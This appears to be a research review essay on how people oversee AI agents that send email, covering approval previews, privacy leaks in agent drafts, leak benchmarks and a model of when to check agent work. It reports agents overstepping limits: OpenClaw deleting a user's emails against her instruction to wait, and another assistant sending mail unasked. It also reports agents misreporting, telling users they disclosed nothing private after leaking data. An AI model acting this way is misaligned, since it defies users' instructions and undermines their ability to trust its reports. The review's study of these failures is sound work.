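Better signals may exist inside the models. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) studied three small open models on programming and database tasks. The probabilities the models assigned to their own words predicted success poorly, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.70. Predictors trained on the models' internal activity did better, and the best one in each test scored between 0.70 and 0.84. But people who use commercial agents can't see that activity, so the companies that run the agents would have to turn it into a warning.

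Even if an agent's confidence ratings had an AUC in that range, much of the doubtful work it sent to a person for checking would be correct. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that answers factual questions with a 25% error rate and an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. With an AUC of 0.85, the figure would be about 28%.

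### When errors become rare

As agents improve, high trust becomes easier to justify on average. A user who puts 98% confidence in every output of an agent that is right 99% of the time is almost perfectly calibrated, but can't tell which 1% of outputs are wrong.

A run of good work also becomes a less reliable guide to the error rate. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the user would need to see about 300 flawless outputs in a row and be certain of noticing any flaw.

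Good evidence from other fields shows that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as the radiologists did with cancers. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, combining more people's judgements increased the share of targets missed when only 10% of the images contained the target. This happens when most individuals miss the target. If each person has a 60% chance of missing it, a majority of three will miss it 65% of the time, even if their judgements are independent.

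The errors that better agents still make may also be harder to notice. Yona and colleagues argue that more sophisticated output is harder for users to verify, but they don't measure this. The idea is plausible if progress removes obvious errors first. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 50 obvious errors, of which a reader catches 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which the reader catches 10%. The reader misses 50 errors. If a better agent makes 10 obvious errors and still makes 50 subtle ones, the reader misses 46 of the 60. If it instead makes 30 of each kind, the reader misses 30. None of the studies described here compared how many errors people miss in work from older and newer agents, which would help show which case is closer to the truth.

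A more accurate agent can leave people better off even if they become worse at checking its work. In the earlier example of an agent with a 10% error rate, 61 errors in 1,000 outputs got past the reader. With a 1% error rate, only 10 get through even if nobody checks. The advantage can disappear if people delegate more, or hand over work where mistakes do more harm. A person who delegated 100 jobs to the first agent let about six errors through. If they delegate 1,000 jobs to the second and check none of them, ten errors get through.

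## Why do people want to approve emails before an agent sends them?

An average error rate counts all of an agent's mistakes equally, but people want to check some jobs more closely than others. Someone may let an agent search a folder unsupervised and still want to see every email before it is sent. Pochampally and colleagues measured this difference by having the same 20 students use OpenClaw for five everyday jobs, including the email to a professor.

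### One agent, five jobs

The students were computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. Twelve had tried a tool that acts on a person's behalf, most of them only a few times. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and took place on a study computer with invented documents and a test email account.

The students first had the agent find a tuition deadline in a folder of receipts and other papers. Then came the email. After that the agent compared three internship offers, planned two days around three assignments, an exam, a club meeting and a work shift, and picked out which version of an assignment was ready to hand in. These are the average answers to four of the seven questions that followed each job, on a 1 to 5 scale:

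| Job | Success | Trust | Wish to approve | Wish to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Email to professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Internship comparison | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Submission check | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Pochampally and colleagues compared 20 students' ratings of five jobs using a Friedman test, which ranks each student's ratings and checks whether the same jobs tend to rank high or low. The test statistic was 34.95 for the wish to approve (*p* < .001) and 16.08 for trust (*p* = .003). Dividing each by 80 (20 students × one less than the number of jobs) gives Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement between the rankings to 1 for identical rankings. *W* was 0.44 for the wish to approve and 0.20 for trust. Both ratings differed between jobs by more than chance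 would easily produce, but the students agreed much more about which jobs they wanted to approve than about which jobs they trusted the agent to do.

In pairwise comparisons, people wanted to approve the email more than each of the other four jobs. Trust was lower for the email than for the file search, the internship comparison and the submission check, but the researchers report no significant difference from the schedule. The trust results are also less robust. Correcting for multiple comparisons roughly tripled the *p*-value for the email against the submission check, from .005 to .014. Five jobs make ten possible pairs, and correcting for all ten would raise this *p*-value to about .05, the usual threshold for significance. The approval results would remain significant after that correction.

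Students' wish to check the result was strongest for the email, at 3.80 against 3.15 to 3.65 for the other four jobs. The differences were not significant, but a study of 20 people can easily miss a moderate difference, so the wish may still have differed between jobs. For the other four jobs, students wanted to check the result more than they wanted the agent to ask first, but for the email they wanted the agent to ask first more, by 0.85 points. This may be because the email had already been sent by the time they answered the questions.

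People's wish to approve emails rose sharply, but they can approve a draft without reading it. The rise therefore doesn't show that they want to verify emails more than other work.

### Regretting an email that was good enough

All 20 students wrote that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most also thought the email was adequate or good. One student called it risky to let the agent send emails without a second look, "but it did a good job with the information provided".

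Pochampally and colleagues named this combination delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorisation. They distinguish it from dissatisfaction with a wrong result and from "automation surprise", a term from research on aircraft cockpits for confusion about what a machine has done or why. These students knew what the agent had done, but had wanted a say in it.

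One student had even told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The email did not exist when the student gave the instruction, so the student had agreed to the agent emailing the professor about the project, but not to the specific wording.

The evidence that students regretted the delegation is weaker than the ratings. The researchers inferred regret from written comments instead of asking about it directly. Two of them sorted the comments into categories, with 91% agreement. The comments answered a question about the most confusing or risky part of the job, which invited complaints. Everyone named the missing preview, which shows that it was the most obvious risk but not how much it bothered them. The researchers also cite the approval rating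 of 4.65 as a sign of regret, but a person can want an agent to ask next time without regretting the delegation.

The email also had the lowest success rating of the five jobs, more than a point below the submission check. Some students may have wanted a preview because they disliked the email they got. Group averages can't show whether the students who most wanted approval were also the least satisfied.

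The schedule drew a milder version of the same reaction. Eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved it as a file without telling them, and the comments were uneasy even though nobody else would see the file and anyone could delete it. The wish to approve was still only 2.55 for this job, so people can dislike an undisclosed action without wanting to approve each one in advance.

### Was it because the email could not be taken back?

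Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students withdrew trust because sending an email is irreversible and visible to others. They argue that stakes alone cannot explain the ratings, since they had classed the submission check as high-stakes and the email as only moderate. Students also agreed strongly (4.60 out of 5) that they would rather approve "important" actions, yet they gave the high-stakes submission check the lowest approval rating. This argument is reasonable but limited, because the researchers assigned the stakes themselves, and handing in an invented, ungraded assignment may not have felt very important to students.

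However, they had also classed the submission check as irreversible. If irreversibility made people want to approve an agent's work, some people should have wanted to approve this job too. But the label describes handing in the assignment, and the agent only named a file and left the rest to the student, so the comparison is between an agent that acted and one that gave advice.

The email was the only job in which the agent sent anything, other people saw the result, or a mistake could embarrass the student in front of them. It was also the only one whose main product took effect before the student had seen it. Any of these features, or a combination, could have produced the same ratings. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't isolate the cause, and that the result is partly a reaction to a version of OpenClaw that sends without showing a draft. They call for an experiment that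 varies reversibility and visibility separately. It could include an agent that permanently deletes private files and one that posts a public comment its user can remove. Each would need versions with and without a preview.

The researchers also did not vary the order of the jobs. The email always came second, after a harmless file search, so it was the first time these newcomers saw the agent do anything beyond finding an answer. Later jobs may have drawn less concern because the students were getting used to the agent, or because a schedule seemed less worrying after an unexpected email. The researchers are somewhat reassured that other ratings, such as how well students understood what the agent was about to do, did not differ significantly between jobs. That would count against a general effect of order, but it is weaker evidence against an effect of surprise at the agent's first unannounced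 action, which would probably affect the wish for approval more than the other ratings.

They also argue that the demand for approval would be even stronger with real accounts and less technical users. Real consequences may well have that effect. But 15 of the 20 students were already worried about security and unintended actions before they started, and computer scientists may worry more than most people because they know what can go wrong.

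### Drafting and sending

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between letting AI write an email and letting it send one. The researchers built an agent for organising university seminars, which involves inviting speakers, following up with those who don't reply and resolving clashes. Ten people aged 21 to 30 used it on two consecutive days to fill four dates with four speakers, whose replies came from language models. Before, between and after the sessions, they rated how comfortable they were with letting AI write several kinds of email, and with letting it both write and send them.

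With practice, people's comfort with the agent drafting emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8 out of 7, and their comfort with it drafting and sending them rose from about 3 to 4.3. The gap between the two hardly closed, going from about 2.7 points to 2.5. Both questions covered the same types of email, so doubts about the agent's writing can't alone explain the gap. Handing over the sending matters in itself, but these ratings don't separate losing the chance to read the message from the fact that it reaches someone. The sample was small, and no real speaker received anything during the sessions.

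Comfort with automatic sending rose most clearly for first invitations, which follow a formula, and did not change significantly for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant wanted to double-check those emails because they were "usually not in the plan". To write one, the agent has to work out what is unclear, what is missing and how to ask for it. The email in the student study was this kind of message, so students might have been more relaxed about a routine confirmation.

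People seem quite willing to have AI draft important emails when they can read the result. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who handle email at work repeatedly chose which of two emails they would rather have AI draft. They mostly chose the one that would take more effort to write. They were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose emails involving an important sender, and only 4.8% of the reasons they gave mentioned avoiding risky or sensitive tasks.

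These participants also misjudged their own motives. They ranked urgency as their main reason, although it did not predict their choices. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences. That is too strong, because effort came a close second in the same ranking (2.18 on average, against 2.06 for urgency). Still, the mismatch is a good reason for caution about the 4.65 for approval. Students may sincerely want a preview but be wrong about why, and they may stop reading previews after a week.

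Some users insist on approving messages before an agent sends them. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined posts by OpenClaw users and quotes one who kept a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human". Others complained when the agent asked again about steps they had already approved. Not everyone will want even that one rule, and by August 2026 users of Anthropic's Claude could let it send Gmail messages without approving each one, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026).

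Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about whether they could undo an action, whether it matched what they wanted, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. This suggests that irreversibility is one reason people want control, but probably not the only one.

### When an agent mishandles someone's mail

The best-documented email incident of 2026 affected the user's own inbox and involved no outside recipient. In February, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta whose job is to keep AI systems doing what people intend, connected OpenClaw to her inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer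 it was on, as she described in a post that drew nearly 10 million views.

Yue attributed the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the agent replaces earlier material with a shorter version. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the shortened version left out her instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had tested the same routine on a small practice inbox for weeks and told another user that its success had made her overconfident. Those tests were poor evidence of how the agent would handle her real inbox because the practice inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

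Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, a speaker Ahmed quotes said it deleted the whole inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails. All three accounts trace back to Yue's posts. When she confronted the agent, it apologized and said it had saved a rule, much like her original instruction, to get explicit approval before acting.

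Yue wanted control because she stood to lose her own mail, even though no outsider had received an embarrassing message. This is a single case, but it suggests that people can want to approve an agent's actions even when no outsider would see them.

A smaller incident in August comes closer to delegation regret. Instinct, an AI personal assistant then in private access, sent an email from the account of Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, without checking with her. The email was apparently harmless, but Stanton said it had broken her trust, and she disconnected the assistant from her email, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026). The company behind Instinct later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. The record relies on only one news report, but it describes someone actually withdrawing an assistant's access, whereas the students only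 filled in a questionnaire.

### Speaking in someone else's name

An email from an agent arrives under its user's name. If an agent sends a professor a rude email on a student's behalf, the professor will think the student is rude, whereas a flawed schedule reflects badly on nobody except perhaps the agent.

People may not feel that a message AI wrote for them is theirs. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes a finding by Draxler and colleagues that writers feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) cites evidence that when communication fails, users feel less accountable and blame the AI. Someone who feels only partly responsible for a message may read it less carefully, even though the recipient holds them fully responsible. A teacher writing to a parent has even more responsibility,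 because the teacher also speaks for the school.

Agents that speak for people can also change how those people behave afterwards. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users about AI systems trained on a person's data to act as that person online. The imagined uses included turning down invitations, commenting on friends' posts and introducing oneself to new contacts. Participants saw clones as convenient and comforting, but also as a threat to their authenticity and a source of suspicion among the people they talk to. They also tended to behave more like their clones, to avoid awkward mismatches. The uses were mostly hypothetical, but email could easily create the same problem. If an agent tells a colleague that its user is thrilled to join a committee, the user may have to act more enthusiastic than they feel.

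### How recipients react to AI-written messages

Researchers who first studied AI-written messages assumed that recipients would know or suspect that AI had written them. In 2019 Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans, and readers trusted the hosts less if the profiles were labeled as written with an AI assistant. In 2022 Liu and colleagues reported that people trusted the writer of an email less after learning that AI had been involved.

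Later work suggests that the effect depends on what the message is for. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, ran two studies with 399 people in all. In the first, participants imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend, John. The event went badly, and John sent a message that either apologised or blamed them. Half the participants saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of the message. (ChatGPT had in fact written all of the messages, so the label was the only difference.)

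Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to communicate as John had. The researchers turned the two ratings into a score:

warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating).

A score of 0.5 means the message gives no evidence of whether John is warm or cold. Suppose an apology is rated 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, which gives a score of 0.8. If the label changes those ratings to 7 and 4, the score falls to 0.64, so the apology is still evidence that John is warm, but weaker evidence.

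The label made an apology a weaker sign of warmth and blame a weaker sign of coldness. In the second study, it lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies, but not for boasting and blame. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that readers treat an AI-assisted message as less informative about its sender, rather than simply thinking less of the sender. Appearing to have an agent's help would then hurt senders most in messages where they most want to seem sincere, and might not hurt them at all in a complaint.

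These messages were imaginary and explicitly labelled, but real emails usually have no label. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI alteration made no difference to how trustworthy or transparent readers found the posts. The researchers had expected the altered posts to score higher because they were more clearly written. But readers could barely tell which posts AI had altered, and when unsure they assumed a human had written them. So readers seem to penalize the use of AI only when they see a label or suspect it. An unusually quick reply or an uncharacteristic phrase might be enough to make them suspicious.

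This fear of seeming insincere doesn't explain the student result very well. Both reviews of earlier research suggest that it is strongest when people write to friends and family, where they feel less authentic using AI. People are fairly comfortable using it for formal messages. An email asking a professor to clarify a requirement is fairly formal, yet students wanted to approve it more than anything else they delegated.

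Approval can't remove the penalty either, because a recipient who reads AI use as a lack of effort doesn't see the time the sender spent checking the draft. A more practical reason to want a preview is that the sender can take out a false promise, a wrong fact or a sentence they would never say.

### Missing context and matters of taste

An agent can read a student's project files and still not know that the professor has already answered the question twice in class. The student may not think to mention this until the draft reminds them. This is probably what the student who wanted to "include or exclude some particular context" meant, and it explains why people who give clear instructions at the start still want to see the draft.

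What an agent should leave out depends on the people involved. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 people to judge messages that shared private information in 60 everyday situations. Each situation had nine versions, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifying information. Participants imagined being the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about. Either a human or the sender's AI agent shared the information.

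In one study, a participant imagined a friend's agent telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent traumatic experience. The participant would accept a general account but not a more detailed one. Across the study, people were less tolerant of identifying information when an AI agent shared it. But when the message was about someone else, recipients were more accepting of some detailed versions from an agent, as long as these didn't identify the person. No fixed rule about how much to disclose would satisfy everyone, and a sender checking a draft may not notice an unwelcome detail.

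Tone is even harder to check than the assertions and ticket prices in earlier experiments, because it has no right answer. Long and colleagues describe some seminar organisers who chase a silent speaker after two days and others who wait a week. One rule supplied with their agent advised asking busy speakers for more dates because they would probably reply more "if you beg". Some organisers would be happy to do that, but others would be mortified if an agent begged on their behalf. An organiser who used the agent for real invitations wanted speakers to "feel they are special", and a message with no errors can still fail to do that.

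The sender is therefore the best available judge of whether a message is acceptable, at least until the recipient replies. In the student study, only the students judged the emails, and they did so after OpenClaw had sent them. The messages went to a test account, so no professor said whether the tone was right, and nobody knows how many of the 20 emails a preview would have improved.

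## Does reviewing a message prevent harmful disclosures?

A preview gives the sender a last chance to delete something the recipient shouldn't know. But a private detail can be true, relevant and well phrased, so it doesn't look like a mistake.

Whether a detail is private also depends on who will read it. Researchers mostly use Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move only in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes each movement by five things: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. If a colleague mentions surgery so that you can cover their shifts, you can tell the manager who draws up the rota, but probably not a client. In this sense, a leak is a disclosure that breaks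 the norms, even if nobody has stolen anything.

### A message to Mum

In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) tested whether people notice leaks in an agent's draft. They gave each of 300 US adults one of six scenarios, such as updating colleagues on Slack, posting about a trip on Facebook or replying to a friend who was applying for a job.

Participants first wrote the message themselves, using fictional notes, calendars and chats. They then read an agent's draft and said whether they preferred it, preferred their own, or thought both looked good. Privacy had not come up in the survey until this point. Next, participants saw a list of the sensitive details in the agent's draft and said how harmful it would be to disclose each one to that recipient.

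In one scenario, the user's mother asks on Messenger how work is going. The agent replies that the team is expanding into emerging markets and the tech sector this quarter, and that the user has been analysing financial projections for promising opportunities. It adds that colleagues ran a 5K for local schools. Mentioning the run is harmless, but the rest of the reply comes from a confidential company strategy.

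Suppose a participant writes to Mum only about the run, and later rates both work details as harmful to disclose. Their own draft contains neither detail, so its disclosure rate is 0%, while the agent's draft contains both, so its rate is 100%. If a participant rates only one detail as harmful, the rate is based on that detail alone, and if they rate neither as harmful, the rate is zero. The researchers averaged these rates over all participants.

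Harmful disclosure averaged 15.7% in people's own drafts. But 48.0% of participants preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good, and Zhang, Guo and Li report that harmful disclosure rose to 55.0% in the messages people chose. That figure counts "both look good" as accepting the agent's draft, which is reasonable if the agent will send it unless the user objects. They report 38.4% when they count only clear preferences for the agent's draft.

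### Six ways of choosing

The researchers used a clustering method to sort people into six groups based on their choice, reasons, harm ratings, how much they disclosed, and their trust in the agent before and after the leaks were pointed out. Four people fitted none of the groups.

| Group | People | Message chosen | Later called a detail harmful | Median trust (1–7), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
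| Protected privacy deliberately | 85 (28.3%) | Own | Yes | 5, then 2 |
| Wanted their own voice, saw harm later | 38 (12.7%) | Own | Yes | 5, then 3.5 |
| Wanted their own voice, saw no harm | 22 (7.3%) | Own | No | 5, then 5 |
| Found the agent useful, saw harm later | 64 (21.3%) | Agent's or both | Yes | 6, then 5 |
| Found the agent useful, saw no harm | 58 (19.3%) | Agent's or both | No | 6, then 6 |
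| Disclosed the same details themselves | 29 (9.7%) | Mixed | Yes | High, unchanged |

Only the 85 people in the first row chose their own draft and gave privacy as a reason. Another 38 avoided a disclosure they later considered harmful, but none of them mentioned privacy when explaining their choice. They mostly wanted the message to sound like them. One admitted that their message might not have been professional, "but it still had my voice". If the agent had imitated their voices better, these people might have chosen its draft, including the harmful disclosure.

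Of the 216 people who later saw harm in the agent's draft, 85 (39%) had rejected it for privacy reasons. A preview offered little protection to the 29 people who had written the same harmful details themselves, because they would have had to object to their own choices.

Trust fell most among people who had protected their privacy deliberately, from "slightly trust" to "distrust". Those who had found the agent useful and later saw harm still slightly trusted it, and were about as comfortable as before with letting it draft and send messages. Across the whole sample, the share who raised privacy concerns about using the agent rose from 15.3% to 36.7%. Participants read the draft and answered the questions about harm before giving their second ratings, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

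The group figures also suggest that the published disclosure rates are too high. By the researchers' definition, the 58 people who found the agent useful and saw no harm should have a rate of zero. The 15.7% average for people's own drafts is equivalent to 47 people disclosing everything they considered harmful. About 6 of those 47 come from the 64 people who found the agent useful and saw harm later, since their own drafts had an average rate of 9.6%. Accepting the agent's draft raises their rate to 100%, while the other groups' rates stay the same. The total becomes

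47 − 6 + 64 = 105,

or 35% of 300. Counting only clear preferences for the agent's draft gives about 29%. If the 58 people who saw no harm also count as disclosing everything, the total is 163, or 54%. This is so close to the published 55.0% that the researchers probably included them by mistake. Even at 35%, harmful disclosure more than doubled.

### Every draft leaked

Zhang, Guo and Li chose scenarios in which the agent's draft contained every sensitive detail on their list. The drafts came from older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 70B. The study therefore measures how people review drafts that disclose sensitive details, but not how often agents write such drafts.

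Because the study included no clean drafts, it also can't show how many harmless messages people would reject. People who wanted messages in their own voice would probably have rejected many of them.

Participants couldn't edit the agent's draft, so someone who preferred it might still have cut a sentence before sending it. Those who answered "both look good" hadn't decided to send anything. The scenarios were hypothetical and nobody sent a message; real consequences might make people more careful. On the other hand, participants wrote their own draft first, which gave them something to compare the agent's version with. Users don't normally have that. Only 17 of the 300 participants had used an AI agent before.

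The study also treats each participant's harm ratings as the standard, and these are less reliable when the private information is about someone else. In the therapist scenario, the agent's Facebook post described a named patient's recovery from substance use. Only 50% of participants thought it harmful to reveal that he had been sober for 180 days, and only 32% objected to the remark about his "remarkable progress". One participant's own post named the patient and exaggerated how long he had been sober. By contrast, 88% of participants in the trip scenario objected to publishing the time they would check into their own hotel. A patient would have good reason to want someone stricter than the sender to judge what a message reveals.

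### Why a good draft hides a bad disclosure

The most informative participants are the 64 who found the agent useful and saw harm only later. They had mostly left the harmful details out of their own messages, then accepted an agent's draft that included all of them. More than half (56.2%) said they chose the draft partly because it had more detail. Why they missed the leaks is a matter of interpretation.

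One plausible explanation is that someone writing a message to Mum would need a reason to include the company's strategy, while someone reviewing a draft that already includes it needs a reason to remove it. If reviewers are checking whether the message is friendly, accurate and complete, the extra detail counts in its favour.

Comparing a draft with its sources can expose errors such as a wrong date, but it won't necessarily prevent a harmful disclosure. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to request a $12,500 grant for a community health fair and to take the budget from the organisation's bank records. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote an email with the right budget, but added that the organisation had $5,423.15 in its checking account. A careful reviewer who looked up the balance would find it correct, which would make the disclosure look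 more trustworthy.

The results could have other explanations. Participants had to type their own drafts in a short paid survey with pasting disabled, which may have kept the drafts brief, and a brief message leaves out most details whether or not its writer has thought about privacy. Participants may also have thought of some harms only because the survey asked about them. Asking half the participants about harm before they chose would help show whether they had overlooked a concern they already had or the question had given them a new one. Including drafts without leaks that match the length of the leaking ones would also help, because people who just like detail would accept both kinds equally often.

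### How often current agents leak

Several groups have measured leaks in newer agents' messages, but none has measured the rate for everyday email. Fu and colleagues come closest, because they did not limit their test to cases that had already made a model leak. They simulated 125 workplace tasks in which an agent had to find information and pass it on, with sensitive material mixed in. The nine models they tested, mostly from 2024 and 2025, disclosed something sensitive in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 27.8%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but an agent can avoid many leaks by saying very little, and DeepSeek-R1 conveyed only 53% of the information the recipient needed, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

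Tamber and colleagues tested leading commercial models on scenarios that had already made other models leak, and the models leaked in 23% to 41% of their messages. Adding one instruction, to consider the relationship between sender and recipient before disclosing anything, reduced this to between 14.5% and 30%. The commercial models they tested on PrivacyLens, the collection that supplied the six scenarios in the 300-person study, leaked in 38% to 51% of cases. But they criticise how PrivacyLens labels information as sensitive. In one case, it labels the dates a user is available as sensitive even though she asked the agent to send a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation.

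Even when people are looking for leaks, they don't fully agree on whether a draft discloses too much. Tamber and colleagues asked 599 people to compare drafts and mark any that did. Two people judging the same draft agreed 78.4% of the time.

Their figures allow a rough comparison between instructing the agent and reviewing its work. GPT-5.5 leaked in 23.3% of messages without the extra rule and 14.5% with it. If a reviewer instead caught 39% of the leaks and raised no false alarms, the earlier formula puts the share of leaking messages among those that passed at

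0.233 × 0.61 / (1 − 0.233 × 0.39) = 15.6%.

One sentence of instruction would then prevent about as many leaks as a human reader. Using both would leave about 9.4%, if the reader still caught 39% of leaks when there were fewer to find. The 39% comes from different people reading different drafts, so this is an illustration and not a forecast. The instruction also made some models leave out relevant information more often. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 16.5% of messages with the instruction, up from 10.8% without it.

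Stress tests produce much higher leak rates because their designers search for situations that cause leaks. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) report an average of 67.9% across 15 agents, ranging from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn against reading these rates as estimates of real-world risk. The newest agents still do badly on such tests. In October, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks that had already made another agent leak. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate, 32.5%, when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code software. In OpenClaw, the agent software from the student study, it leaked on 43.6% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked on 94.4% in Google's software.

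The same agent can also leak information on one attempt at a task and not on the next. When Claude Opus 5 did each task five times in Claude Code, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose to 46.0%.

### Interfaces that point to sensitive details

Software could check a message for personal information if reviewers don't think to. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a panel that appears when someone tries to send a chatbot a message containing such information. It looks for names, email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses, dates of birth and US social security numbers, and includes a warning that it may have missed something. A similar panel could work for an agent's outgoing email.

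Software can easily find most of these details because they have a recognisable form. Agents already seem relatively careful with them. In the tests by Guo, Chen and colleagues, the 12 agents leaked an average of 17.1% of protected credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The panel would flag nothing in the message to Mum.

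A more capable detector judges the message in its context. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment in which an agent spoke for each of 450 participants in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Participants had given the agent real information about themselves, including things they didn't want the others in the chat to know. One version of the agent asked for approval before every message. Another asked only when a separate language model judged that a message might contain something sensitive, and sent the rest by itself.

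People who were asked to review only messages flagged as possible leaks were better at identifying leaks than those who had to approve every message, and felt more in control. This may be because the selective requests showed them which messages to read closely, though the experiment did not test that explanation separately. The benefit also depends on the detector, because any leak it misses is sent without review.

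Software can also remove the details itself, but it needs information about the message's purpose. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model delete sensitive content from drafts without telling it about the task. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages that contained everything the recipient needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The results were much better when the agent, before writing, named the recipient and listed what was appropriate to tell that person. Among the tasks the agents did not refuse, this reduced leaks from 51.7% to 16.2%, and more messages contained everything they should. An interface could show the same list to the user beside the draft. For example, "Your mother: general news about work, no company plans" would prompt the user to check whether the content is appropriate for the recipient, when they might otherwise be thinking about tone. None of these researchers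 tested such a display with users.

Agents may already have some of the knowledge needed to prevent harmful disclosures. *Privacy in Action* (2025) reports that they often recognise information as sensitive but disclose it anyway. It also reports that an automatic check of who is sharing what with whom reduced leaks by more than 75%.

An agent's assurance that it disclosed nothing private is a poor substitute for review. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 sessions in which agents leaked private information while using a web browser. In 34.5% of them, the agent told its user that it had disclosed no personal details or account information. Many of the leaks came from what the agent did on a website rather than anything it wrote, so there was no draft to review. For example, opening a help page for a particular subscription plan reveals which plan the user has.

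## When should an agent stop and ask?

A person can review an email only if the agent stops before sending it. But each time the agent stops, the user has to come back, work out what it has done and decide whether it may continue. An agent that asked before every click would take up more attention than it saved.

### The quickest places to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the stopping points that let a user finish a task correctly in the least time. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five jobs, such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. For four of the jobs, participants checked only when the agent had finished, and seven of the eight disliked this.

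Most of them first checked whether the final screenshot matched what they had asked for. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid everything from that step onwards.

The model turns this routine into an expected time. Suppose the user knows that everything up to step *i* is right, and the agent will next stop after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

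*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *K* + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.

*C* is the time the user needs to confirm the result at step *j*. *P* is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right, which leaves only the steps after *j*. *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish those. *F*(*m*) is the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one. If it is, the user spends *D*(*m*) inspecting the steps up to the mistake and *K* explaining it, and the agent spends *R*(*m*) redoing steps *m* to *j*. The redone steps may go wrong again, so the user is only sure of the work up to step *m* − 1, and the shortest expected time to finish from there is *V*(*m* − 1). A computer can work backwards from the last step, picking the next stopping point with the smallest *T* at each stage.

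### A task with two steps

Suppose an agent has to find a date in meeting notes and then enter it in a calendar. It does each step correctly 90% of the time. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one minute. We can leave out *K* because the user has to explain every mistake no matter when they find it.

If the first step is known to be right, the expected time for the second is

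*V* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *V*),

which gives 1.33 minutes. The user always spends a minute confirming. One time in ten they also spend a minute inspecting and a minute waiting, and then have to confirm again. Checking after each step means doing this twice, so it takes 2.67 minutes.

With a single check at the end, the first step is wrong 10% of the time. The user inspects one step, waits for the agent to redo two, and is back at the start. The first step is right and the second wrong 9% of the time, in which case the user inspects two steps, waits for one, and needs another 1.33 minutes on average. The expected time *E* is therefore

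*E* = 1 + 0.1 × (3 + *E*) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33),

or 1.88 minutes. Checking once is clearly quicker.

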